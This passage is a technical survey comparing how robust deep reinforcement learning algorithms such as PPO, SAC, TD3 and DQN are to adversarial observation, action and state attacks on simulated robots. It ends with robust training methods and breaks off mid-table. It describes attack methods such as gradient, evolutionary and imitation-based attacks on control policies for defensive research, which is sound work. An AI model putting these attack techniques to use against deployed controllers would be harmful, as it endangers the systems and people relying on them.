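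The reward may also play a part. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues, 2024) lists the reward functions for several of these robots. Ant's reward at each step is its forward speed plus 1, minus a penalty for contact forces and half the sum of its squared actions. If all eight motors run at 0.5, the action penalty is 1 point per step. Halving the actions reduces the penalty to 0.25, which saves 750 points over 1,000 steps if the robot walks just as fast. A policy that uses more force than it needs could therefore score higher under an attack that weakens its motors.

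Observation attacks that change each reading in proportion to its value leave most of Ant's readings unchanged, because those readings are zero. At the same nominal budget, these attacks change far fewer readings on Ant than on the other robots.

Ant may also explain why the paper's claims about TD3 conflict. According to the discussion of the results, TD3 was the most robust algorithm under both simple and gradient attacks. But according to the conclusion, DDPG and TD3 were the most sensitive to gradient attacks on observations, and the two most robust algorithms under simple attacks became the most sensitive under gradient attacks.

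Both statements could follow from the same data because the robustness score averages signed percentage changes, so gains under one attack offset losses under another. With Ant included, small MAS budgets apparently raised TD3's return by almost 100%. Suppose TD3 lost 50% under FGSM and 50% under PGD but gained 90% under MAS. Its average loss would be about 3%, compared with 30% for an algorithm that lost 30% under all three. TD3 could have the best average and still be one of the worst choices against an observation attack. Liu and colleagues report that TD3's gain under MAS disappears without Ant, so the claim that TD3 was the most robust to gradient attacks deserves little weight.

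### PPO, SAC and TD3 with faulty motors

Ayabe and colleagues tested PPO, SAC and TD3 with an action attack that works the same way on every algorithm. The attacker multiplies each motor's force by a separate factor, which stays constant for the whole episode, as if some motors were worn and others too strong. The factors range from 0.7 to 1.3 for Hopper and HalfCheetah and from 0.5 to 1.5 for Ant.

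The search for the worst factors used differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidates, combines the better ones and discards the worse ones. For HalfCheetah, it used 90 candidates over 30 generations. The search needs only the returns, so it does not require choosing a gradient for each algorithm. The table gives average returns over 1,000 episodes.

| Robot | Algorithm | Clean | Random factors | Worst factors found | Share kept |
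|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 2,529 | 1,456 | 346 | 14% |
| Hopper | SAC | 3,148 | 1,945 | 445 | 14% |
| Hopper | TD3 | 3,439 | 2,706 | 487 | 14% |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 6,822 | 6,579 | 5,985 | 88% |
| HalfCheetah | SAC | 7,664 | 5,610 | 2,841 | 37% |
| HalfCheetah | TD3 | 7,076 | 5,801 | 3,713 | 52% |
| Ant | PPO | 5,698 | 4,975 | 2,654 | 47% |
| Ant | SAC | 6,070 | 4,226 | 942 | 16% |
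| Ant | TD3 | 5,154 | 3,349 | 685 | 13% |

PPO kept a clearly larger share of its return than SAC and TD3 on HalfCheetah and Ant. All three had similar clean returns, so a lower starting return doesn't explain the difference. PPO also led on both robots with random factors, and that lead doesn't depend on how well the search worked. On Hopper, all three policies lost about 86% of their return.

This appears to contradict Liu and colleagues, who ranked SAC and TD3 above PPO under simple attacks. But their ranking combines observation and action attacks, so SAC and TD3 could have gained their lead from the observation attacks. The action attacks also differ. Ayabe and colleagues keep each motor's factor constant for the whole episode, which can leave a robot lopsided, whereas Liu and colleagues' random rules set new directions at every step. Ayabe and colleagues report the spread between episodes,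 so neither study establishes how often a newly trained PPO policy would beat a newly trained SAC policy.

### Policies trained from recorded data

Ayabe and colleagues mainly investigated whether offline reinforcement learning yields less robust policies. Offline algorithms learn from a fixed set of recorded steps, whereas PPO, SAC and TD3 collect their own experience by trying actions. Ayabe and colleagues tested the offline algorithms BCQ and TD3+BC, which keep the policy close to the recorded actions, and IQL, which avoids estimating the value of actions missing from the data.

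All three algorithms did very badly under attack when trained on recordings of expert policies. On HalfCheetah, BCQ's return fell from 11,414 to 244 and TD3+BC's from 11,713 to 1,227. On Ant, all three ended with negative returns. Ayabe and colleagues concluded that the weakness comes mainly from offline training itself.

Their own results cast doubt on this. They also trained the offline algorithms on recordings of a weaker policy, which they call the medium dataset. The table shows the average of the three algorithms in each group under the same attack.

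| Robot | Self-collected data (PPO, SAC, TD3) | Offline, expert data | Offline, medium data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,039 → 426 (14% kept) | 2,533 → 376 (15%) | 1,733 → 649 (37%) |
| HalfCheetah | 7,187 → 4,180 (58%) | 10,814 → 595 (6%) | 5,536 → 3,281 (59%) |
| Ant | 5,641 → 1,427 (25%) | 4,467 → −1,280 (none) | 3,980 → 1,711 (43%) |

Under attack on Hopper and Ant, the offline policies trained on the medium dataset earned more than PPO, SAC and TD3 and kept a larger share of their return. On HalfCheetah, they kept as large a share. Offline training therefore can't be the whole explanation. Ayabe and colleagues attribute the improvement to the wider range of situations in the medium data.

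The training data affected robustness more than the choice of offline algorithm did. On HalfCheetah, BCQ kept 2% of its return when trained on expert data and 63% when trained on medium data, whereas the three offline algorithms trained on the same expert data kept between 2% and 10%. Anyone comparing two offline policies needs to know what data each was trained on before attributing a difference in robustness to the algorithm.

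*Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) also found little difference between offline algorithms. Before further training, its IQL policies did about as well as its TD3+BC policies or slightly worse. Fine-tuning the IQL policies with SAC under attack made them substantially more robust in every environment.

### Moving the robot itself

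*Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) tested saved policies from a public collection, one for each combination of algorithm and robot. The attacker changes the robot's true state by moving its joints or body slightly at one moment, as a bump in the ground might, and then lets the policy continue. The attack succeeds if the robot later breaks a safety rule, such as staying upright.

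They first tried random changes and then used Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of the results so far to choose what to try next. The table gives the percentage of attempts that made the robot unsafe, with random changes first and the optimized search second. (ACKTR is a relative of A2C with a different update rule.)

| Algorithm | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
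| A2C | 1.29 → 2.18 | 0.36 → 9.43 | 0.17 → 1.26 |
| ACKTR | not tested | 0.90 → 14.54 | not tested |
| DDPG | not tested | 1.63 → 11.84 | 0.42 → 4.43 |
| PPO | 0.41 → 5.27 | 0.38 → 4.68 | 1.47 → 11.78 |
| SAC | not tested | 4.40 → 5.88 | 2.82 → 14.83 |
| TD3 | not tested | not tested | 5.79 → 12.79 |
| TRPO | 1.71 → 1.97 | 0.77 → 4.83 | not tested |

The ranking of the algorithms changes from robot to robot. Under the optimized search, PPO had the lowest failure rate of six algorithms on HalfCheetah and the highest of three on Hopper. DDPG had the second-highest rate on HalfCheetah and the second-lowest on Ant.

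The ranking of algorithms also changes with the strength of the attack. On HalfCheetah, SAC had by far the highest failure rate under random changes but one of the lowest under the optimized search. The search raised A2C's failure rate 26-fold and SAC's by only a third. Either SAC has few weaknesses that random changes don't expose, or the search worked badly against it.

These percentages are hard to translate into risk. At each moment of an episode, the search makes 40 attempts, 10 at random and 30 guided by its model, and the percentage is the share of all attempts that succeed. A rate of 2.5% could mean that one of the 40 attempts succeeded at every moment, so an attacker could topple the robot at any moment. It could also mean that all 40 attempts succeeded at one moment in 40 and none succeeded at the others. A real attacker needs only one success, so the share of moments with at least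 one successful attempt would be a better score.

The test also does not measure return, so a policy that moves slowly could score well just because it is harder to topple. Xiong and colleagues describe their PPO policy for HalfCheetah as not well trained, so its first place on that robot is weak evidence of PPO's robustness.

### Attacks made for one algorithm and used on another

If attacks made for a policy trained with one algorithm also work on policies trained with others, keeping the choice of algorithm secret offers little protection.

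Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, gave early evidence that adversarial examples transfer on Pong, but only from one DQN to another. Liu and colleagues put the success rate of their black-box attack at 70%. Behzadan and Munir's main attack interferes with the target while it is still learning, so it does not measure the robustness of a finished policy.

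Huang and colleagues tested how well attacks transferred between every pair of their top policies. Attacks were weaker when transferred to a policy trained with a different algorithm, but they still lowered the return significantly on most games. L1 attacks, which change a few pixels by a large amount, transferred best. In most cases, they did nearly as much harm to a policy trained with a different algorithm as with full access to the target.

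*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that Fan and colleagues found similar transfer in strategy games. Attacks designed for DQN also worked against other DQN policies, A2C and PPO. Attacks designed for A2C needed more frequent changes when used on other algorithms, but still markedly reduced those algorithms' returns.

An attacker who can't train a policy on the task can copy the target instead. *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019) describes how to imitate a DQN, A2C or PPO2 policy using 1,000 to 5,000 recorded examples of its behaviour, then use attacks developed on the imitation against the original.

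How well failures transfer from one policy to another can vary widely. Xiong and colleagues took the altered states that made one Hopper policy fail and placed other policies in them. The table shows the percentage of these states that also made each of the other policies fail.

| States that made this policy fail | A2C also failed | PPO also failed |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | 100% | 13% |
| PPO | 98% | 100% |
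| TRPO | 97% | 23% |

The PPO policy did not fail in most of the states that made the other policies fail, while the A2C policy failed in almost all of them. Yet the direct search made PPO fail in 5.27% of attempts and A2C in 2.18%. PPO therefore looks more robust than A2C to attacks found against other policies, but less robust to attacks aimed at it directly.

This reversal may have occurred because the A2C policy had never learned to continue from the middle of PPO's gait. Xiong and colleagues found the altered states close to the path that each policy normally follows, so A2C might have failed in PPO's states even if nobody had moved the robot. The comparison lacked a control that placed A2C in PPO's unaltered states, which would show how many of the failures came from the attack.

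How often the same states caused different policies to fail also varied between robots. On Ant, over 78% of the states that caused the DDPG policy to fail did the same to every other policy tested. On HalfCheetah, few of the states that caused the SAC policy to fail harmed the others. A second policy trained with a different algorithm might therefore be a useful backup in one system but fail along with the first in another.

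### Agents with a world model, and applied tasks

Unlike PPO, SAC and the other algorithms above, model-based agents such as Dreamer learn both a policy and a world model that predicts the results of their actions. Dreamer compresses each image into a short internal description and remembers earlier ones, so a false observation can keep misleading it after the attack stops.

In 2026, *ARB4WM* compared four agents of the Dreamer family on 20 robotics and control tasks, using five attacks. The first, like MAD, changes the policy's action distribution as much as possible, and the second makes the policy's actions as random as possible. The third lowers the agent's value estimate. The fourth distorts the agent's internal description and memory, and the fifth creates a conflict between what the agent predicted and what it sees.

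Attacks on the value estimate, the memory or the predictions could do as much harm as attacks on the policy, and early or frequent changes were especially harmful. Comparing Dreamer with PPO using only attacks designed for PPO could therefore make Dreamer look more robust than it is. All four agents in the study share the same basic design, so the results don't show whether a world model makes an agent more or less robust than SAC.

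Any ranking of the four agents also partly reflects their clean scores, because *ARB4WM* divides the area under each curve by a fixed constant for each set of tasks rather than by the agent's own clean score. On one set, the original Dreamer would score 0.94 if it lost nothing under attack, while Dreamer-Pro would score only 0.86.

*Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) attacks the world model more directly. One of its attacks changes an image until the model's internal representation resembles that of a different state, and the agent then plans as if it were in that state. The paper illustrates this attack on one world model. It illustrates another attack, which targets predicted movement, on a different world model in a different task.

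Some studies include several algorithms without ranking them. In supplementary tests on HalfCheetah, *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) reports PPO's results under changes to the reward and SAC's under a disturbance. SAC's performance fell, but the two sets of results aren't comparable. Changing the reward after training doesn't test an ordinary PPO policy, because the policy never receives the reward as an input and so only its score changes.

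Studies of applied tasks have a similar problem. Xiong and colleagues attacked controllers for an F-16 jet, a helicopter, and lines of four and eight cars, but they used PPO for the jet and DDPG for the rest. So the failure rates of 2.60% for the jet, 0.26% for the helicopter and about 4% for the cars reflect the tasks as much as the algorithms. Mohan and colleagues ran DQN, PPO and SAC on the same driving task, but the attacks barely affected any of the three.

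### Which rankings recur

The table lists the rankings with the most robust algorithm first. "Level" means the study found little difference. The ranking for Ayabe and colleagues is by the share of return each algorithm kept.

| Study | What the attacker changes | Attack | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Atari | observation | FGSM | A3C and TRPO, then DQN |
| Behzadan and Hsu, cart | action | learned attacker | A2C, PPO, DQN |
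| Xiong and colleagues, Hopper | true state | optimized search | TRPO, A2C, PPO |
| Same study, HalfCheetah | true state | optimized search | PPO, TRPO, SAC, A2C, DDPG, ACKTR |
| Same study, Ant | true state | optimized search | A2C, DDPG, PPO, TD3, SAC |
| Liu and colleagues, five robots | observation and action | simple rules | TD3 and SAC, then PPO, then TRPO and DDPG |
| Same study | observation | FGSM and PGD | mostly level, with DDPG and TD3 last |
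| Same study | action | MAS | mostly level, with SAC last |
| Ayabe and colleagues, Hopper | action | evolutionary search | PPO, SAC and TD3 level |
| Same study, HalfCheetah | action | evolutionary search | PPO, TD3, SAC |
| Same study, Ant | action | evolutionary search | PPO, SAC, TD3 |
| Mohan and colleagues, LunarLander | observation | FGSM | SAC, DQN |
| Same study | observation | PGD | DQN, SAC |

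DQN came last in both older studies, on different tasks and through different channels, so it is less likely that one odd task produced the result. But neither study attacked all its algorithms in the same way, and neither tested DQN against SAC or TD3. In the only comparison of DQN with SAC, the ranking reverses between FGSM and PGD, and the two algorithms had unequal budgets.

PPO's lead over SAC recurs when the attacker changes actions or the true state. PPO beat SAC on HalfCheetah and Ant in both Xiong and colleagues' study and Ayabe and colleagues' study, and it also did better under MAS. However, if neither algorithm were better, one of them would still win all four HalfCheetah and Ant comparisons one time in eight, and one of the four used the poorly trained PPO policy. The best evidence for PPO is therefore Ayabe and colleagues' result, because the clean returns were similar, the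 attack was the same for every algorithm and the gaps were large.

PPO's lead over SAC doesn't extend to observation attacks. Liu and colleagues found the two about equally robust to FGSM and PGD, and found SAC more robust to their simple rule-based attacks, half of which alter observations.

TD3's ranking varied the most across comparisons. It tied for first under Liu and colleagues' simple rules but was among the worst under their gradient attacks on observations. With faulty motors, it kept more of its return than SAC on HalfCheetah and slightly less on Ant. DDPG, the older algorithm that TD3 improves on, usually ranked near the bottom, but on Ant it was harder to topple than TD3, with a failure rate of 4.43% compared with 12.79%.

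## Why algorithms might differ

PPO and SAC differ in their updates, their use of past experience, their randomness and often their networks, so a gap in robustness between them could come from any of these. To find the cause, an experimenter has to change one of them at a time, train each version with many random seeds and attack all the resulting policies in the same way. Few have done this, so most explanations have little support beyond a plausible mechanism.

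### The entropy reward in SAC

SAC rewards a policy for acting unpredictably. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves that this protects a policy against certain changes to the reward and to the dynamics (the rule that determines the next state).

The reward result is simplest for a single decision among A actions. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give a version that shows the temperature α and the attack budget ε:

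worst-case reward = average reward + α(H − ln A) − ε.

Here the attacker can lower the reward of each action by Δ, or raise it if Δ is negative, as long as α ln(average of e^(Δ/α)) ≤ ε. Since ln A and ε are the same for every policy, the policy with the highest reward plus entropy also has the highest worst-case reward.

Suppose one action gives a reward of 2 and another gives 1, with α = 1 and ε = 0.5. A policy that always takes the better action earns 2. The attacker can reduce this to about 0.81 by cutting that action's reward and raising the other's, which the policy never collects. The policy that maximizes reward plus entropy takes the better action 73% of the time. It averages 1.73 without an attacker and at least 1.12 with one.

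The result for dynamics has a catch. To protect the return on a reward r over T steps, Eysenbach and Levine's theorem requires training on a different, pessimistic reward:

r̄ = (1/T) ln r + H(s′|s, a),

where H(s′|s, a) is the entropy of the next state. The reward plus entropy that a policy earns on r̄ then gives a lower bound on its return on r under the worst permitted dynamics. An ordinary SAC run trains on r itself. If the entropy of the next state is constant and α = 1, its guarantee applies to a reward proportional to e^(Tr). Over 1,000 steps, a step that pays 1.01 would then count about 22,000 times as much as one that pays 1.00, which is hardly the return anyone wants to protect.

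The theorem allows only dynamics that don't make normal transitions too unlikely. Some action attacks meet this condition. For example, if an attacker replaces one action in ten, every normal transition keeps at least 90% of its probability. But the theorem also assumes that the next state has finite entropy. A simulator that computes one exact next state from continuous readings, as the cart's does, breaks this assumption.

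Eysenbach and Levine proved that, for discrete actions, the set of permitted dynamics grows with the policy's entropy. Their experiments were consistent with this. When they moved a puck partway through a simulated pushing task, only the policy trained with the largest entropy coefficient coped with the larger moves. On a peg-insertion task, they searched for the most harmful hole position. The maximum-entropy policy still succeeded when the hole shifted by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, but the standard policy failed.

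They also found SAC more robust than TD3 when they added an obstacle or moved a target, but the two algorithms differ in more than their use of entropy. The comparison between entropy coefficients is therefore better evidence of entropy's effect.

Ashlag and colleagues are less optimistic. They argue that the randomness that SAC rewards usually stays close to one route, so a large obstacle across that route can still make the policy fail. They also proved that no entropy bonus can exactly match the worst-case return over a set of dynamics, so the most we can expect is a lower bound like Eysenbach and Levine's.

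### Why the proof doesn't cover observation attacks

Both theorems assume that the policy's action probabilities in each true state stay fixed while the reward or dynamics change. An observation attack changes those probabilities, because the policy acts on a false state. For a fixed policy and attacker, the attack is equivalent to a change in dynamics, but even a tiny error in the observed state could produce a change too large for the theorem to cover.

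Entropy measures how random a policy is in one state, not how much its choices differ between neighbouring states. Suppose a cart policy pushes right with probability 0.9 at one angle and 0.1 at an angle 0.01 radians away. Its entropy is 0.33 at both angles, the same as for a policy that pushes right with probability 0.9 everywhere. An attacker can reverse the first policy's preference by changing the angle by 0.01 radians, but can't affect the second policy.

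Entropy might still help indirectly. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo et al., 2025) gives the example of two bridges across a valley, one short and narrow, the other longer and wide. The narrow bridge is quicker with clear vision, but the wide one may be better in fog. A policy that acts randomly in training will sometimes step off the narrow bridge, so it may learn to take the wide one, where a false reading is also less likely to make it fall.

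A task that ends when the robot falls may add to this effect. According to *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), a fall stops SAC from collecting any more entropy reward, which works like an extra penalty that grows with the temperature. (For continuous actions, entropy can be negative, and the effect would then reverse.)

### Tests with noisy observations

The best controlled evidence on entropy comes from PPO. In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) studied only one algorithm because comparisons between algorithms are so uncertain. They trained ten policies at each of five entropy levels to control two chaotic systems, Lorenz and Kuramoto–Sivashinsky. They used clean observations in training and added random Gaussian noise in the tests.

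On Lorenz, policies became more robust to noise as the entropy coefficient rose. On Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, robustness improved at first but then fell, particularly at the highest coefficient. The entropy bonus shrank to zero over the first quarter of training, so every policy trained on the same objective for the remaining three quarters. The early bonus must therefore have changed which solution training reached.

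Entropy may help policies withstand noise by making their networks smoother. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues multiplied together the norms of each network's layers, which gives an upper bound on how sharply the output can change with the input. As entropy varied, this bound fell and rose in much the same way as the policies' sensitivity to noise. However, the experiment shows only a correlation.

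The result is also limited to random noise and to a percentage score, which depends on each policy's clean cost.

The evidence on SAC is less direct. *Robust Beam Codebooks for mmWave/THz Systems* (2026) credits adaptive entropy for SAC's resilience to noisy feedback while learning to aim radio beams. But the entropy coefficient fell to about 0.001 within 2,000 iterations, whereas Eysenbach and Levine found robustness only with relatively large coefficients. The benefit probably came from steadier learning rather than from randomness in the finished policy. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), mild observation noise during training strongly impaired SAC on two hard walking and running tasks, so the entropy reward didn't prevent noise from disrupting learning.

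To test directly whether entropy protects SAC against a deliberate attacker, researchers could train SAC at several fixed temperatures, attack the trained policies' observations with the Robust Sarsa and learned attacks, and compare policies with similar clean returns. *Viability of Future Actions* did the training step, with 25 seeds per temperature on a pendulum and the Hopper robot.

### Twin critics and target smoothing in TD3

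TD3 trains each of its two critics towards the target

y = r + γ min[Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)], where a′ = π(s′) + noise.

The target uses delayed copies of the critics and the actor. *Dynamic Entropy Tuning in Reinforcement Learning Low-Level Quadcopter Control* (2025) uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, limited to ±0.5.

Both steps make the actor less likely to exploit errors in the critic. Suppose one critic overrates a narrow band of actions, 0.1 wide, by 10 points. If the other critic doesn't share the error, taking the minimum removes it. If both share it, the noise reduces its effect. Even when the actor chooses the centre of the band, only about 20% of the noisy actions land inside it, so the error adds about 2 points to the target instead of 10. An actor that doesn't favour narrow peaks may also change its action less abruptly from one state to the next.

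Liu and colleagues suspected that paired critics helped TD3 and SAC. They also described TD3's noise and SAC's entropy bonus as indirect forms of adversarial training, but did not test this hypothesis.

Smoothing partly resembles adversarial training. Because each target builds on later targets, the critic learns the value of a policy that makes small random errors at every future step. These errors are random rather than worst-case and affect actions rather than observations, so smoothing should help most against small, random action disturbances.

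TD3 isn't the only algorithm whose value estimates account for noisy actions. SAC's critics average over random actions, and PPO and TRPO learn from the returns of noisy actions. Of the five algorithms that Liu and colleagues tested, only DDPG has a critic that assumes noise-free actions from the next step on. That fits DDPG's low ranking but doesn't explain why TRPO also did badly.

Other results count against the hypothesis. SAC collapsed under the MAS attack despite having twin critics. PPO, which has only one critic, kept more of its return than TD3 and SAC on two robots with faulty motors.

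TD3 adds a second critic, target policy smoothing and less frequent actor updates to DDPG. An experimenter could train all eight combinations of these three changes with at least ten seeds each, then attack both the observations and the actions. Each attack would need a newly trained critic instead of the agent's own, because TD3's more accurate critics would give the attacker better information.

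### Small action gaps in DQN

In the earlier cart example, the DQN policy valued left at 61 and right at 64, and it would push right however small the gap. Suppose the gap changes by 40 per radian of angle, 15 per unit of angular velocity, 3 per unit of cart velocity and 2 per unit of position. An attacker who moves all four readings by ε in the worst direction can shrink the gap by 60ε. With ε = 0.06, the gap falls by 3.6, from 3 to −0.6, and the values might become 62.8 for left and 62.2 for right. The policy now pushes left, although each value has changed by less than 3%.

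On the cart, the true gap in value between the two pushes is often zero. If the policy can recover from a push in either direction, both pushes lead to a reward of 1 per step and, ignoring the 500-step limit, are worth 100 at γ = 0.99. The learned policy's choice then depends on small errors in its value estimates. An attacker can easily reverse such a choice, but a single reversal does not reduce the reward. The harm comes from repeated reversals that bring the pole close to falling, where the gap is large.

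The size of the gap is therefore a poor measure of robustness by itself. Multiplying all rewards by 100 would make every gap 100 times as large, but the gaps would also change 100 times as fast with the readings, so the same ε would still flip the choice. Dividing the gap by the sum of its slopes gives a better measure, here 3/60 = 0.05, which estimates the smallest L∞ change that flips the action.

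Part of the difference between DQN and PPO may come from how the policies choose actions. In the earlier FGSM example, the attack reversed the push of a policy that always takes its highest-ranked action, as DQN does. Under the same attack, a policy that samples from its action probabilities would push left only 14.5 percentage points more often.

To separate these effects, an experimenter could run PPO greedily and sample DQN's actions from a softmax over its Q-values, then compare each with its usual version. Measuring the smallest perturbation that changes the action at each step would also show whether DQN policies change actions under smaller perturbations. Zhang and colleagues could not certify any step of their ordinary DQN policies on three Atari games, which fits this explanation, but loose bounds could produce the same result.

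### The network and its smoothness

The network may matter more than the algorithm that trains it. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports attacks on two kinds of Q-learning, on the cart and on a task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. One kind was double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces overestimated values. The other used radial basis functions, which build each action's value from a fixed set of smooth bumps spread across the state space, and it was more resistant to the attacks.

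Pattanaik and colleagues suggest that the deep network's output is "jerky" because it consists of many flat pieces joined at sharp edges. Their settings make this plausible. On the cart, they scaled each reading to between 0 and 1 and gave the bumps a standard deviation of 0.47 (a variance of 2/9), almost half the range. Shifting a reading by 0.05 therefore changes a bump's height by at most about 6% of its peak. A deep network has no such built-in limit. For example, three layers that each triple a difference in their input turn a shift of 0.05 into 1.35.

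Masked gradients probably don't explain the result, because one of the attacks tried many random changes and kept the most harmful one. But the two versions also differed in their training. The deep network used a memory of past steps and a delayed copy of itself, which Q-learning with radial basis functions typically doesn't use. The deep network trained for 50,000 steps on the cart and 40,000 on the hill, while the radial basis version trained for 40,000 and 60,000. Each score was also relative to the policy's own clean return. A controlled comparison would keep the updates, memory and training time the same and change only the function that represents the values.

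Network size often varies with the algorithm too. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues' PPO policies had two layers of 64 units, while Pattanaik and colleagues' DDPG policies had layers of 400 and 300. On Hopper, which has 11 readings and 3 motors, the larger design has about 25 times as many weights. Comparing PPO and DDPG with these settings would also mean comparing two very different networks. Network size can't explain why DQN came last on Atari, however, because Huang and colleagues used the same network design for all their algorithms.

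Some weaknesses may come from the task's images. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, looked for the directions in which a small change to the input affects a policy most. These directions were correlated across Atari games. Korkmaz argues that policies learn to use features that the games share and that are easy to disturb. If so, replacing DQN with PPO may leave much of the weakness in place. Shared features would also help explain why attacks transfer between algorithms. Comparing these directions for several algorithms on one game, and for one algorithm on several games, would show how much the algorithm and the game each contribute.

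### Scaling, squashing and randomness at test time

Much training software divides each reading by its standard deviation, which can make a steady policy fragile. If a policy holds the pole so still that the angle has a standard deviation of 0.01 radians, a false shift of 0.05 radians reaches the network as a shift of 5, far outside its normal input range. For a less steady policy with a standard deviation of 0.05 radians, the same shift reaches the network as 1. Training each algorithm with and without this scaling, and setting the attack budget in radians, would isolate the effect.

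SAC also squashes its actions with the tanh function, which can protect a policy as well as hide its gradient. If the network's output falls from 0.5 to 0, the action falls by 0.46, but if the output falls from 2.5 to 2, the action falls by only 0.02. A policy whose actions are usually near their limits therefore resists small false readings, though a large enough change can still reverse an action. Squashing doesn't protect against an attacker who alters the action afterwards. Adding tanh to PPO would be a simple way to test whether squashing protects a policy.

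Running a policy on its mean action removes the randomness that Eysenbach and Levine's guarantee depends on. In their pushing task, some of the policy's random routes missed the new obstacle, but a policy limited to one route either always misses it or always hits it. *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (2026) reports training results with random actions and sensor-noise results with deterministic ones, so a difference between them could come from either the noise or the switch to deterministic actions. Attacking the same trained SAC policy twice, once with random actions and once with deterministic ones, would separate the two effects without retraining.

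### The states seen in training

An attack can push a robot into positions that its policy rarely encountered in training, and a policy that has trained to recover from such positions should do better. DQN, TD3 and SAC store old experience in a replay buffer and sample from it throughout training. A buffer of a million steps, the size used in *Dynamic Entropy Tuning in Reinforcement Learning Low-Level Quadcopter Control*, still contains the first falls at the end of a million-step run. PPO discards each batch after a few updates, so a PPO policy that has stopped falling no longer trains on falls.

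This should favour TD3 and SAC when an attacker moves the robot, but Xiong and colleagues found no such pattern. The evidence is better for offline training. Ayabe and colleagues found that the same algorithms kept much more of their return when they learned from a weaker policy's recordings than when they learned from an expert's. The clean returns also differed, so the wider range of states may not explain the whole gap.

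For algorithms that collect their own data, an experimenter could start some of PPO's training episodes from states in SAC's replay buffer. If PPO then recovered better from attacks, the states seen in training would be at least part of the cause.

### Controlled evidence and conjecture

Entropy and training data are the only possible causes with reasonably controlled evidence, and neither has been shown to explain a published ranking of PPO, SAC, TD3 and DQN. Scaling, squashing and randomness at test time are supported only by arguments about how they would affect robustness. For the other causes, the table gives the closest existing test.

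| Proposed cause | Closest test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | PPO at five entropy levels, ten policies each | deliberate attacks; SAC |
| States seen in training | same offline algorithms with different recordings | effect of clean return; algorithms that collect their own data |
| Smoother function | radial basis functions against a deep network | effect of other differences in training |
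| Twin critics and smoothing | TD3 against DDPG | which of three changes matters |
| Small action gaps | DQN against A3C and TRPO with the same network design | whether the gaps caused the difference |

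## Robust training against the choice of algorithm

Choosing PPO over SAC is an unreliable way to get a robust policy, because nobody has established why one algorithm's policies resist attacks better than another's. The alternative is robust training, which trains the policy to resist attacks. In the clearest available comparison, which covers observation attacks on two simulated robots, robust training improved the return under attack, and the improvement was three to thirteen times as large as the gap between PPO and DDPG. But the gain depends heavily on the method, and some robustly trained policies lose almost all their return under a strong attack.

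### Penalizing changes in the action

Attacking a policy while it learns, the obvious way to make it robust, can stop it from learning at all. In tests from 2020, ordinary PPO earned a clean return of 3,168 on Hopper. PPO policies trained with a critic-based attack earned 174 when the attack was used at half of the training steps and 6 when it was used at every step.

Zhang and colleagues' SA methods leave the training episodes clean and add a penalty to the loss. Each update has four steps:

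1. Draw a batch of states from the policy's experience.
2. For each state s, search the permitted observations ŝ for the one that changes the policy's output most.
3. Compute a penalty R from the size of that change.
4. Adjust the parameters to reduce the ordinary loss plus κR, where κ sets the weight of the penalty.

The penalty depends on the kind of policy. For SA-PPO, whose network outputs the mean μ of a normal distribution with covariance Σ, it is

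R = ½ Σₛ max over ŝ of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)).

SA-DDPG penalizes the distance between two deterministic actions,

R = √(2/π) × (1/σ) × Σₛ max over ŝ of ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖₂,

where the π under the root is the number and σ is the width of some imaginary noise around each action. Without that noise, the total variation distance would always be 0 or 1 and give training nothing to follow.

SA-DQN penalizes any false observation that brings another action close to the preferred action a*:

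R = Σₛ max{max over ŝ and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c}.

In the earlier cart example, the DQN policy scored right 3 points above left, but an attacker with ε = 0.06 could give left a lead of 0.6, so the penalty in that state is 0.6. Training lowers the penalty until right leads by c under every permitted reading, after which the penalty no longer affects training in that state.

The search in step 2 can use noisy gradient steps (stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD), which may miss the worst observation. It can instead use convex relaxation, which computes guaranteed limits on the network's output. Those limits may be too wide, so the penalty can cover output changes that no real observation would cause.

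On the Humanoid robot, the reward of ordinary PPO fell from 5,271 to 884 under the strongest of five attacks, while that of SA-PPO with SGLD fell only from 6,624 to 6,074. These figures are for one policy per method, but across at least 15 training runs of each method, most SA-PPO policies also outperformed the PPO policies under attack.

The results also depend on the attack. SA-PPO's penalty is the quantity that the MAD attack maximizes, apart from a constant, so MAD is a lenient test of SA-PPO. On Hopper, an SA-PPO policy scored 2,997 points under MAD but only 1,403 under Robust Sarsa.

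The table gives DQN results on Atari games under a ten-step PGD attack with an L∞ budget of one grey level (1/255). Arrows point from the clean return to the return under attack.

| Game | DQN | SA-DQN, gradient search | SA-DQN, convex relaxation | Steps certified (convex relaxation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 → −21 | 21 → 21 | 21 → 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 34 → 0 | 33.9 → 23.7 | 30 → 30 | 100% |
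| BankHeist | 1,308 → 56 | 1,245 → 1,006 | 1,235 → 1,232 | 98.4% |

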